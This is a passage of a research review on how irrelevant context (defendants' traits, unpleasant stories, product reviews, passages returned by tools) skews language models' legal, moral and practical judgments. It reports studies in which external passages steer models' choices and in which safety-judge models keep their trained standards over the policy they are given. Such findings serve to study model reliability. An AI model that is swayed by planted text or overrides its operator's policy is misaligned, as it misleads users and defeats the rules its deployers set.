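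The number of accusers has by far the largest effect, and it is also the factor that most plausibly counts as evidence. Five independent accusations support a conclusion of guilt much better than one does, so a sound reasoner would also become much more likely to convict. With 21% of verdicts guilty overall, an odds ratio of 18 corresponds to roughly 3% guilty with one accuser and nearly 40% with five. Most legal systems nonetheless restrict evidence of other alleged offences, because jurors may convict someone for having a bad record. Whether the models made a mistake depends on whether they should be judging how likely the defendant is to be guilty or what a court may lawfully conclude. The 35-year delay may also be relevant evidence, because memories may fade over that time, and the models' ratings of the accuser's memory statistically explained part of the delay's effect.

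The researchers also showed each model two transcripts side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. o1 consistently picked the landscaper over the dentist, although the models had been slightly harsher on dentists when they judged one transcript at a time. Claude mostly refused to choose. Direct comparisons are therefore a poor way to learn how a model judges each person alone.

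The models' ratings varied much less than people's. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 for people. This gap is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because the human figures include differences between individuals, while each model's figure comes from repeated runs of one system. Claude also ran at a lower temperature, which makes output less random.

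### Sympathy for victims and the effect of prestige

People tend to see victims as more moral than otherwise identical non-victims, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5, Instant and Thinking. In the test case, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The models rated Lucia's moral character on a nine-point scale.

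Lucia behaves identically in both versions, so her rating should not change. It rose by 0.5 points with DeepSeek and 1.9 with Gemini, and the increases for the other three models were in between. People's ratings rose by 0.5, so most of the models showed a stronger bias than people.

Liu also tested whether models, as people do, rate a sexual assault victim's character lower if she first agreed to intimacy and then asked to stop. Liu found no such effect, but only the two ChatGPT versions gave usable answers to both variants of the case. Both rated the victim 9 out of 9 each time, and the top of the scale could easily hide a small difference.

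The remaining cases varied the prestige of a company, a defendant or an expert witness:

- In an employment discrimination case, models awarded employees between 1.6 and 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company. People awarded about 3 times as much.
- In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year longer in prison than a receptionist who did the same. ChatGPT and Gemini differed by about three months or less, in either direction. People gave the doctor about eight months more.
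- When an expert testified that a defendant was mentally fit for trial, an affiliation with Yale instead of Ohio State changed the rated likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10. Among people the difference was 1.5.

Some of these differences might be justified. A prestigious company may also be rich, so a larger award may be needed to deter it. A doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust than a receptionist does. The broken iPad is a cleaner test because it isn't evidence about Lucia's character. Each figure is an average of about ten runs on a single story, and individual runs varied widely. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

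### The order of the evidence

A sound reasoner who has read a whole case file should reach the same conclusion whichever part came first, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, used this principle to test GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence. The model read them in one order or the other, then rated guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the runs, on average, it also rated guilt after the first passage. Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people had judged the same cases in an earlier experiment.

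| Judge | Ratings requested | Innocence passage last | Guilt passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Final only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Intermediate and final | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Final only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Intermediate and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Final only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Intermediate and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

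Everyone gave more weight to what they had read last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, but it remained significant after adjusting for differences between the cases. Each run drew its case at random, so the raw averages in the table partly reflect the mix of cases. Instructing GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect by about 0.3 points, but most of it remained.

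An early rating made people more responsive to whatever came next, but it raised GPT-4o's final rating whichever passage came last. Earlier questions might also have affected the mock jurors' verdicts, because Sun and colleagues asked nine questions before requesting a verdict, including how typical a sex offender the defendant seemed. Their pilot study with GPT-4o and Claude omitted these questions and still found harsher treatment of White defendants and of those with several accusers. The questions therefore did not create these effects, though they may have changed their size.

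### Imitating particular jurors

Some lawyers and researchers want to use simulated jurors to predict how real ones will react, which is a different goal from reaching the right verdict. A model that ignored race entirely would judge more fairly than the people in the 2023 experiment did, but it would be worse at predicting their judgments.

In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tested how well models imitate people. About 1,200 American adults read a robbery case in which another defendant had confessed. Each person saw one of four versions of the confession. Some versions named the accused, and others referred to them only indirectly, for example as "the other person". The participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely they were to find the accused guilty because of the confession. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then received the same case along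 with each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and had to answer as that person.

GPT-4.1's ratings were off by 2.52 points on average, Gemini's by 2.93 and Claude's by 3.36. People differed from the average human rating by 2.03 points. GPT-4.1 had almost no tendency to rate the confession too high or too low. Claude underrated it by 2.34 points and Gemini overrated it by 0.81, so simulated juries using different models could reach opposite conclusions about the same confession.

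Here the personal details describe the juror, not the accused, and they should affect the model's answer if they affect real people's answers. But a model may exaggerate their influence. In informal tests before the main experiment, Harrington and Stillwell noticed that a simulated Latina nurse was more likely to raise discrimination, while a simulated White veteran often stressed law and order. In the main results, errors tended to be larger for Black, Hispanic, poorer and less educated jurors, particularly with Claude and Gemini.

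### Unpleasant stories before a moral choice

Psychologists have reported that people become more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, by Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, tests whether the mood of an unrelated passage affects models similarly. The researchers assembled 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into positive, neutral and negative. In a positive text, "you" enjoy a quiet breakfast with the newspaper. In a neutral one you brush out an elaborate hairdo, and in a negative one a foul-smelling drunk man grabs your sleeve outside a station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty. Unlike steering experiments, which directly change a model's internal representation of an emotion, the texts only describe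 unpleasant experiences.

The experimenters placed these texts before problems from three benchmarks. MoralChoice offers two actions in a short scenario, Norm Bank asks whether an everyday action is wrong, and a collection from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" asks who is to blame in a personal conflict. For MoralChoice, the measure is

m = p(follows the rule) / [p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)]

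where p is the probability the model assigns to choosing each action. If a model assigns 60% to the action that follows a moral rule, 15% to the one that breaks it and the rest to other words, m is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. The researchers averaged m over both orders of the options.

About half of the MoralChoice scenarios have a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The average values of m in these clear cases were:

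| Model | No text | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues report shifts of over 30% even in clear cases. That figure comes from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, for which the average m was 29.7 percentage points lower with negative text than with no added text, a relative fall of 31%. Neutral text alone accounts for 20.5 of those points. Compared with neutral text, negative text lowered m by 9.2 points in Llama, 12.7 in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma. Llama seems to do worse at the task when any story is added, while the unpleasant content itself caused Qwen's drop.

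For GPT-4.1, the fall in clear cases was statistically significant but under 1 point compared with neutral text. The probability of choosing the wrong action more than tripled, but only to 1.25%. The negative texts had no significant effect on GPT-4.1 compared with no text, either in the ambiguous scenarios or on any of the five possible verdicts on the Reddit posts. The images had little effect on the two small models that could process them, shifting m by at most 2.2 points compared with no image.

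Llama and Qwen were more sensitive to the negative texts in clear cases than in ambiguous ones. In the ambiguous scenarios, Llama's average was only 1 point lower with negative text than with neutral text, and Qwen's was 5.5 points lower. A reasoner who gave mood a little weight should be affected less in clear cases, just as Brandt's debts mattered less once the footage had settled the case. Shifts in opposite directions may partly cancel out in the ambiguous averages, but this would not justify the shifts in the clear cases.

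One possible explanation is that the models were predicting behaviour. The texts describe what just happened to "you", and the question asks what you would do next. Someone who has had a miserable morning may well be less helpful, so the text is some evidence about how that person will act, though not about how they should. Qwen3-4B's written reasoning supports this explanation. After a story about a dirty flat, it included speculation that the user might be in a bad mood because of a roommate. On a smaller set of 50 clear scenarios, the negative texts lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 95.5% to 88.0% with reasoning off and from 99.4% to 98.2% with reasoning on.

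Prediction is a less convincing explanation for the Norm Bank results, because there the model judges the action of someone else, who had nothing to do with the unpleasant story. The model might still be imitating an irritable judge. Compared with neutral text, the negative texts raised the probability of the verdict "It's wrong" from 17% to 33% in Qwen and from 35% to 50% in Gemma.

With negative text, the models were less likely to blame the Reddit posters, which complicates the idea that a bad mood makes models harsher. Shaw and colleagues emphasise that the verdict "everyone sucks here", which blames both sides, became more common. In Qwen it rose from 3.3% with no text to 6.3% with negative text. But the verdict that only the poster was at fault fell much more, from 48.5% to 12.4%. Neutral text also lowered that verdict, to 22.1%. Llama's results changed in the same direction, but by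 less.

### Finding the facts that matter

Most moral benchmarks leave out details that don't matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that this spares models much of the task, because they don't have to pick out the relevant facts themselves. They compared GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 with ordinary people, first on 12 published moral vignettes and then on 12 new ones that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details.

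For each vignette, the models and people identified the morally relevant features, gave each a weight, explained why it mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 assessors per experiment then compared the answers in pairs. A statistical model converted their choices into a score for each system, which can be used to calculate how often assessors would prefer its answers to those of ordinary people.

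On the published vignettes, four of the six models were significantly better than people at identifying the relevant features, and none was significantly worse at any of the five tasks. On the new vignettes, three models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features:

| Model | Preferred to people, published vignettes | Preferred to people, new vignettes |
|---|---|---|
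| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

GPT-4o and o1 lost their advantage but did not fall significantly behind. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighting the features. No model was significantly worse at explaining why the features it chose mattered or at reaching a clear conclusion, so the models mainly had trouble deciding what to consider.

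Kilov and colleagues compared the first response from each model with the best of several human responses to each vignette, so the human answers were not typical. This makes the models' success on the published vignettes more impressive and their lower scores on the new ones less damning. It doesn't explain the change between the two experiments, because the selection worked similarly in both.

It is less certain that the irrelevant details caused that change. The new vignettes could not have been in the models' training data, while the published ones might have been. The researchers also removed morally loaded wording that could have pointed to the relevant facts. A paired test would compare each new vignette with a version that lacks only the irrelevant details. If the models did as well as people on those versions, the details would be the cause. Assessors rated professional philosophers'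 responses to the new vignettes no better than those of ordinary people, so either the philosophers had no advantage at this task or the assessors could not recognise it.

### When a relationship is a good reason

Many people would blame a man less for lying to the police about someone's whereabouts if he did it for his daughter than if he did it for a stranger. Even if they are wrong to do so, they have not misunderstood the facts. A feud in a murder mystery matters only as evidence of what someone did, whereas in a moral question a relationship can itself create a duty or an excuse. A model that changes its verdict when told that the man lied for his daughter instead of a stranger has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

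This objection is strongest for difficult dilemmas. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) takes its scenarios from the ambiguous part of MoralChoice because the right verdict in those cases depends heavily on context. It places the same kind of act, such as deceiving someone or breaking the law, in many situations. A model that gave the same verdict on every deception would be very stable but a poor moral judge.

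*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also builds on the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas. They are short and consistently written, so an experimenter can change one contextual factor at a time, and they are less likely than the famous trolley problems to have appeared in training data. They also suit comparisons between models and people. If a model gives a relationship two or three times as much weight as people do, that is a good reason to look more closely. But people may give it too much or too little weight, so matching them does not prove that a model is right.

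The clear cases in MoralChoice largely avoid the objection. Even if an unpleasant encounter at a station partly excuses being short-tempered, it doesn't excuse ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The victim's need for help settles the question, just as the railway footage settles whether Brandt took the cash box. Changing the order of evidence also avoids the objection, because it adds no facts. Other designs keep the conflict fixed and change only how someone tells it or whom it concerns.

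### Retelling the same conflict

In *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote interpersonal dilemmas from Reddit without changing the underlying conflict. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as the models changed their own verdicts on repeated runs (4% to 13%). Telling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial edits but changed with the point of view.

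Some sensitivity to viewpoint is reasonable. A person describing their own quarrel has an interest in looking good, so a careful reader may trust the account less than one that seems to come from a bystander. But a change of narrator in an otherwise identical account is weak evidence about what happened. It should change the verdict only in close cases, and the dilemmas whose verdicts withstood superficial edits do not look especially close.

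The same experiments also added persuasive material, some of which counts as evidence. Narrators who admitted to a pattern of behaviour received more blame, as one would expect from a sound judge, because a repeated offence is usually worse than a single lapse. Appeals to what other people thought also increased the narrator's blame. Attempts at self-justification often backfired.

Gender is a better test than viewpoint because it is usually irrelevant to who is at fault in a quarrel. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 conflicts from the same Reddit forum, each between the poster and one other person. They had GPT-4o rewrite every post in four versions, one for each combination of the two people's genders (male or female). Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault.

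| Model | Verdicts that changed | Share of changes favouring women | Net shift in favour of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 points |

Many of these changes could be random. When GPT-5 mini judged the same version five times, on average only 90% to 93% of its verdicts matched the majority. But random changes should favour men and women about equally often, so the evidence of bias is the consistent advantage for women.

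The gender of the person being judged mattered less than the gender of the other person. Female posters had 9% to 52% lower odds of being blamed. When the other person was a woman, the poster's odds of blame were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high, depending on the model. The largest ratio, for GPT-5 mini, would raise a 2% chance of blame to about 16%. In one example, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree is worth the rent and debt. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but GPT-5 mini, Llama and Qwen blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

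The example also changes a gay couple into a straight one, but the type of couple cannot account for the general pattern. When the poster is a woman, making the counterpart a woman changes a straight couple into a gay one, and the poster's blame still rises. Across all posts, the effect of the counterpart's gender did not depend significantly on the poster's gender.

The effect was stronger in conflicts about communication and relationships, where physical strength would usually matter little, and weaker in family conflicts. This makes it hard to justify on the grounds that women are more often physically vulnerable and identical conduct can therefore do them more harm, although that argument could justify a different verdict about a threat or a shove. Sharma and colleagues also asked the models how much sympathy the counterpart deserved and whether that person was reasonable, harmed or in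 need of protection. These assessments changed along with some of the verdicts, but the pattern differed between models and did not indicate a single cause.

A changed verdict does not show which verdict was wrong. The models excused some posters when the other person was a man but blamed them when that person was a woman. Reddit users had considered a disproportionate share of these posters at fault. In those cases, the models agreed with Reddit users when the other person was a woman, so if Reddit users were right, the models' mistake was to excuse the same treatment of a man.

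## Unrelated passages in everyday decisions and automated evaluation

Much of what a language model reads before it answers is even less relevant than details such as a defendant's job or a partner's gender, which at least describe someone in the case. A web search may return a whole page when only one sentence is relevant, and people often include unrelated details when they describe a problem.

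### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic and law

The early experiments used school arithmetic, where the answers are indisputable. For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added an irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father.

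When code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, wrote out its steps, adding an irrelevant sentence to the problem lowered its accuracy from 95.0% to 72.4%. The model often used the number from the added sentence. In a problem about how much Maria spends on soap, the added sentence was that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months, and in one answer the model wrote that Maria buys soap every ten months. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%).

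No basic prompting method got more than 18 of the 100 problems right every time, whichever sentence was added. This measure is strict because the test included about 40 versions of each problem. A model that got each version right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would solve every version of only about 30 problems.

Models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 11 benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with a random document added, by 19.6% with an unrelated chat history, and by 38.3% with a passage that another model had written to resemble the question. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary average fell by about 29% in the last condition. The lookalike passages lowered the score by only 4.5 points on a mathematics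 competition but by 51 points on questions that require combining several documents. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% even on simple counting questions, with five distracting snippets.

Legal questions are closer to the judgments people ask models to make. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) point out that legal benchmarks present facts that a lawyer has already selected and ordered. People who represent themselves in court tend to bury the important facts in a long story. To imitate this, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams, and added either 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery on each side of every question. In another version, they put two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer options.

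Accuracy generally fell for the three small OpenAI models that Lou and Shin tested (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini), and the ranking of the models changed. Lou and Shin describe the experiment as a primer, not as definitive evidence. With 100 questions, a gap of four or five correct answers could easily be due to chance. They also removed the line breaks from the padded questions so that the layout wouldn't reveal where the question was, and this alone may have made the questions harder to read. But scenery is about the easiest padding to ignore. A tenant's account of a rude landlord is on the same topic as the legal question, and the arithmetic results suggest that this kind of detail lowers accuracy more.

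### Good and bad news from other workplaces

When a model gets a sum wrong after extra text is added, the text may only have made the problem harder, without pulling the model towards a particular answer. Zheng and colleagues test for such a pull by pairing passages that point in opposite directions.

Their first set contains 24 workplace choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action, such as whether the arts centre should try its new way of folding greeting cards on a few sets first. Each choice has two passages about other organisations, one a bad account and one a good account. For the greeting cards, the bad account is the insurer's digest, in which new procedures looked fine at first but failed after long repetition, while in the good account they kept working. The table shows how often each model chose the less cautious action with separate reasoning turned off.

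| Model | No passage | After bad account | After good account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.7% | 39.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2% | 16.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | 6.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8% | 0.7% | 82.7% |

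All eight models mostly chose the cautious action after bad accounts and the less cautious one after good accounts. The largest shift was in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate of choosing the less cautious action fell by 49.9 points after bad accounts, to about 15 times in 2,880. Claude Opus 4.7 moved by 40 points in one direction and 42 in the other. Both models' rates fell close to zero, and Sol's fell further because it started higher, so the larger fall does not mean that Sol is more suggestible than Claude.

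Sol's 50.5% rate without a passage probably combines tasks where it almost always chose the action with tasks where it almost never did, rather than a roughly even split on every task. The evidence is the wide confidence interval around its fall, from 34 to 65 points. Nearly every task ended at zero, so each task's fall was about equal to its starting rate, and an interval this wide over 24 tasks implies that many starting rates were close to 0% or 100%. In many tasks, Sol therefore probably abandoned an action that it would otherwise have chosen almost every time.

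It is less clear whether this was unreasonable. A model can make the same choice every time while favoring it only slightly, and then slight evidence is enough to reverse it. The tasks also contain very few facts. The greeting-card task is one sentence and two options, with no decisive evidence like the railway footage in the cash-box case. The bad account is also close to advice, since the insurer reports that failures cost less where firms limited their first use of a new procedure.

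The introduction to each passage may also have contributed. The models received the sentence "Read the following external document", then the passage, then the task. Someone who hands a colleague a report and immediately asks a question usually wants the colleague to use the report. A model that assumes the same about the passage has misjudged what the user wanted, which is a different mistake from misjudging the evidence.

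Results from a single layout can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues varied the style of the answer labels and the place of the instruction to answer only with a label. Across these six formats, the bad accounts lowered the five open-weight models' average by between 8 and 24 points, and Gemma's response changed direction between some of them. The three commercial models moved in the expected directions in every format. Since they answered with reasoning off, this says little about how they behave when they can think first. (With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B still shifted in both directions.)

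### Opinions from Reddit

The workplace passages are synthetic, but the tasks on housing, energy and remote work use real Reddit comments. In one task, a fictional person expects to stay in the same community and can buy a home or keep renting. One comment is from someone who likes fixing things and hates renting, and the other is from a former owner who enjoys no longer worrying about leaves and broken washing machines.

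Replacing one comment with its opposite changed the five open-weight models' probability of choosing an option by 56 percentage points for housing, 40 for energy and 28 for work. Compared with a neutral passage on the same topic, the housing and energy comments still moved the models 13 to 32 points towards the option each comment favoured.

If the probabilities for housing were symmetric around 50%, a gap of 56 points would mean about 78% with one comment and 22% with the other. Each comment would then shift the odds by a factor of about 3.5, slightly more than the debts did for Brandt. That is a large effect for one stranger's housing preference, but these tasks have no correct answer, and a comment can legitimately raise a consideration that the task leaves out, such as the cost of repairs.

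### Reviews of the wrong product

This justification does not apply to the product choices. All 24 tasks follow the pattern of the charger example and state that the listed specifications are authoritative. In half of the tasks, the wrong product is cheaper but fails one requirement, like the 60-watt charger. In the other half, the wrong product meets every requirement but costs more.

Each product has three positive reviews and three negative ones, all about things the rule doesn't cover. Each task has five versions: no reviews, praise of the right product, criticism of the right product, praise of the wrong product, and criticism of the wrong product. The five open-weight models again answered without separate reasoning.

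Without reviews, the wrong product had an average probability of 9.09%. The main result combines the two conditions that ought to favour it, praise of the wrong product and criticism of the right one. Across these, its probability rose to 19.91%, more than double. But nearly all of the increase came from one of the two conditions:

| Change in the wrong product's probability (points) | Right product praised | Right product criticised | Wrong product praised | Wrong product criticised |
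|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −3.0 | −0.4 | +19.3 | +19.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | +1.2 | +4.3 | +29.9 | +25.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.3 | +5.1 | +17.2 | +16.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.3 | +1.4 | +26.3 | +20.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.5 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Average | +0.2 | +2.4 | +19.2 | +17.1 |

On its own, praise of the wrong product tripled that product's probability, to about 28%. Criticism raised it almost as much, to about 26%. Reading that the 60-watt charger came in an ugly box would be unlikely to make a shopper want it more, so the models were not treating the reviews as reasons. Changing which product the reviews described moved the probability by 16.89 points, while changing criticism to praise moved it by only 2.19.

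Being mentioned cannot be the whole explanation, though. The wrong product's odds start at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9.1%. Reviews of it, averaged over praise and criticism, raise that probability to 27.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. If a mention helped either product equally, reviews of the right product would divide the odds by the same factor, lowering the wrong product's probability to about 2.6%. Instead, it rose slightly, to 10.4%.

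These averages could reflect two effects combined. Any review might roughly double a model's odds of misapplying the rule, and also shift the odds towards the product it names by a slightly smaller factor. This is only a rough calculation from averages, and the experiment can't separate the two effects because every review describes one of the two options. Reviews of a third product would show how much extra text alone increases errors.

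In the main result, the increase was larger when the wrong product failed a requirement (13.5 points) than when it qualified but cost more (8.1 points). The first error is more worrying because the buyer ends up with a charger too weak for the laptop. One possible reason for the difference is that the disqualified product is always cheaper, so a model that overlooks the failed requirement would have an obvious reason to choose it.

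Llama's results changed by less than 4 points in every condition, so not all models without separate reasoning have this weakness. Larger commercial models might do as well or better, but Zheng and colleagues did not test them on the product tasks.

### False claims about wind energy

In the last set of tasks, the correct answers came from published sources that the models didn't see. The five open-weight models had to accept or reject nine false statements about wind energy, for example that the oil in a turbine's gearbox needs changing every 500 hours. Before each statement, they read a passage about everyday activities in another field, this time without an introductory sentence telling them to read it.

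Average acceptance of the false statements rose from 13.7% to 28.2%. It rose for all nine statements and in every model, with increases ranging from 8.5 percentage points in Gemma to 22.8 in Mistral. After the same passages, average acceptance of nine true statements on the same subjects stayed at about 89%. The passages therefore did not simply make the models more agreeable, although acceptance of the true statements had less room to rise.

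Zheng and colleagues say that the passages provide no evidence about the claims, but their example makes this debatable. It describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent complete changes of lubricating fluid, which is the false claim about turbines applied to another machine. Someone who knew nothing about gearboxes could reasonably take this as a hint that turbines need frequent oil changes too. The true statement is only that gearboxes require oil, so the sawmill story adds little reason to accept it. If the other passages match their claims as closely, one would expect reasoning by analogy to produce some of the difference between true and false statements.

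Even so, the analogy is a poor basis for judging a specific figure of 500 hours. An average shift of this size multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.5. The sawmill is somewhat relevant, like a motive, but a model that knows the facts about turbines should barely react to it. The result also differs from the effect of repeating a falsehood, because the models became more likely to accept a statement that the passage never made.

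### Passages that arrive through a tool

Assistants usually receive web pages and documents as tool output, which the software marks as separate from the user's messages. A model could take this to mean that the text is only reference material. To test whether the separation helps, Zheng and colleagues repeated the workplace choices with the passage in either a user message or a tool response. The figures show how far each passage moved the models in the expected direction.

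| Model | Bad account, user message | Bad account, tool | Good account, user message | Good account, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.5 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 24.4 | −13.9 | 28.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.8 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 8.0 | 19.3 | 8.4 |

The tool did not reliably remove the effect, as Zheng and colleagues conclude, but it often made it much smaller. Llama's response to bad accounts fell from 37 points to 8. Gemma's hardly changed, and Mistral became less cautious after reading about failures, which is not an improvement either. The comparison used only one answer format and one order of the options. It also changed the position of the passage, so it's hard to say what made the difference. Relying on the tool boundary would protect a developer with some models but not others.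 Reminders to be critical or objective also left most of the influence in place.

### Safety judges that keep to their own rules

The opposite failure is ignoring information that should decide the answer. Companies use language models to check messages against written safety policies, and these policies differ. A newspaper may need to allow descriptions of violence that a children's service would block. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tests whether 13 models follow the policy they receive. The models include GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three models trained for safety checks.

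The explanations that helped the judges on NovelPrompts covered slang and events from after July 2024, around when many of the models' training data ended. They raised the average F1 score by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On MultilingualPrompts, a set of 779 French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese requests, the judges kept the same verdict on over 70% of the samples whether the added text was relevant or not. This consistency is not in itself a fault, because most of the models probably already knew the local terms, and a correct verdict should stay the same.

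Changing the policy is a fairer test because it changes which verdict is correct. One new policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for help. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges needed to change over 15% of their verdicts to comply, but they changed only about 5%. The policy was the decisive information, and the models' own safety standards should have been background.

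An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this. The judges were about as accurate without the researchers' standard policy in their instructions as with it. A company whose rules resemble those of the large AI developers could therefore test a judge, find it accurate and never learn that it wasn't applying the company's policy.

When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of the judges classified every example about sports correctly, so a failure to understand unusual instructions does not fully explain their errors. However, Tiny Aya and the Claude models misclassified between 15% and 45% of the texts that were dangerous in the ordinary sense but safe under the sports rule. The researchers then kept the two altered policies but removed every reference to safety, asking the judges to sort the messages into class 1 and class 2. The judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often,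 though still less often than the policies required. The words "safe" and "unsafe" evidently led the models to apply a standard learned in training.

Some of this rigidity may be deliberate, because a model that accepted any new definition of "safe" would be easy to manipulate. But a model acting as a judge is supposed to apply someone else's rules, and a newspaper editor who permits descriptions of violence isn't trying to trick it.

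These results seem to conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, whose models responded to passages that should have made little or no difference. Differences in the tasks and the irrelevant text could explain this. The safety judges had learned firm answers to questions about self-harm or violence, whereas models are not trained to decide how many greeting cards to fold first. The judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, about which they had presumably learned less. The irrelevant text in the safety tests explained some other request and favoured neither verdict, while the workplace accounts favoured one action and each product review named one option. But a firm answer does not fully protect a model, since the reviews affected models that already chose the right product about 91% of the time.

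Irrelevant text also changed some of the safety judges' verdicts even though their overall accuracy barely moved, so they are less resistant to it than their accuracy suggests. The judges that changed most after relevant explanations also tended to change most after irrelevant ones, and Nemotron-Safety-Guard changed most in all four comparisons. A company that picks a judge because it responds to new information may therefore get one that also responds to irrelevant information.

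## Why a salient cue can outweigh the deciding fact

A model that recommends the 60-watt charger has already received the requirement of at least 65 watts. One explanation for mistakes like this is that models use *shortcuts*. A shortcut is a rule of thumb that links a salient cue to an answer and skips the facts that should decide it. The account has four steps:

1. In the text a model learns from, a cue usually goes with a particular answer. Short distances, for example, usually go with walking.
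2. A new question contains the cue, which makes the usual answer very probable.
3. Something else in the question, or something everyone knows, makes this case different.
4. The model does not apply that fact, so it gives the usual answer.

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four leading models that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. On the first try, 42 recommended walking, and only 5 answered correctly ten times out of ten.

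Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, attributes such errors to the pattern in step 1, in which models have seen millions of examples where walking to a nearby place is sensible. Eight models averaged only 40% on five of its brainteasers of this type, such as whether to walk or sail to a boat repair dock 100 metres along the shore. They averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, perhaps because classic examples, such as lily pads that double in number every day, are common in training data. But Tang did not measure how common either pattern is, so both explanations remain interpretations.

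### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

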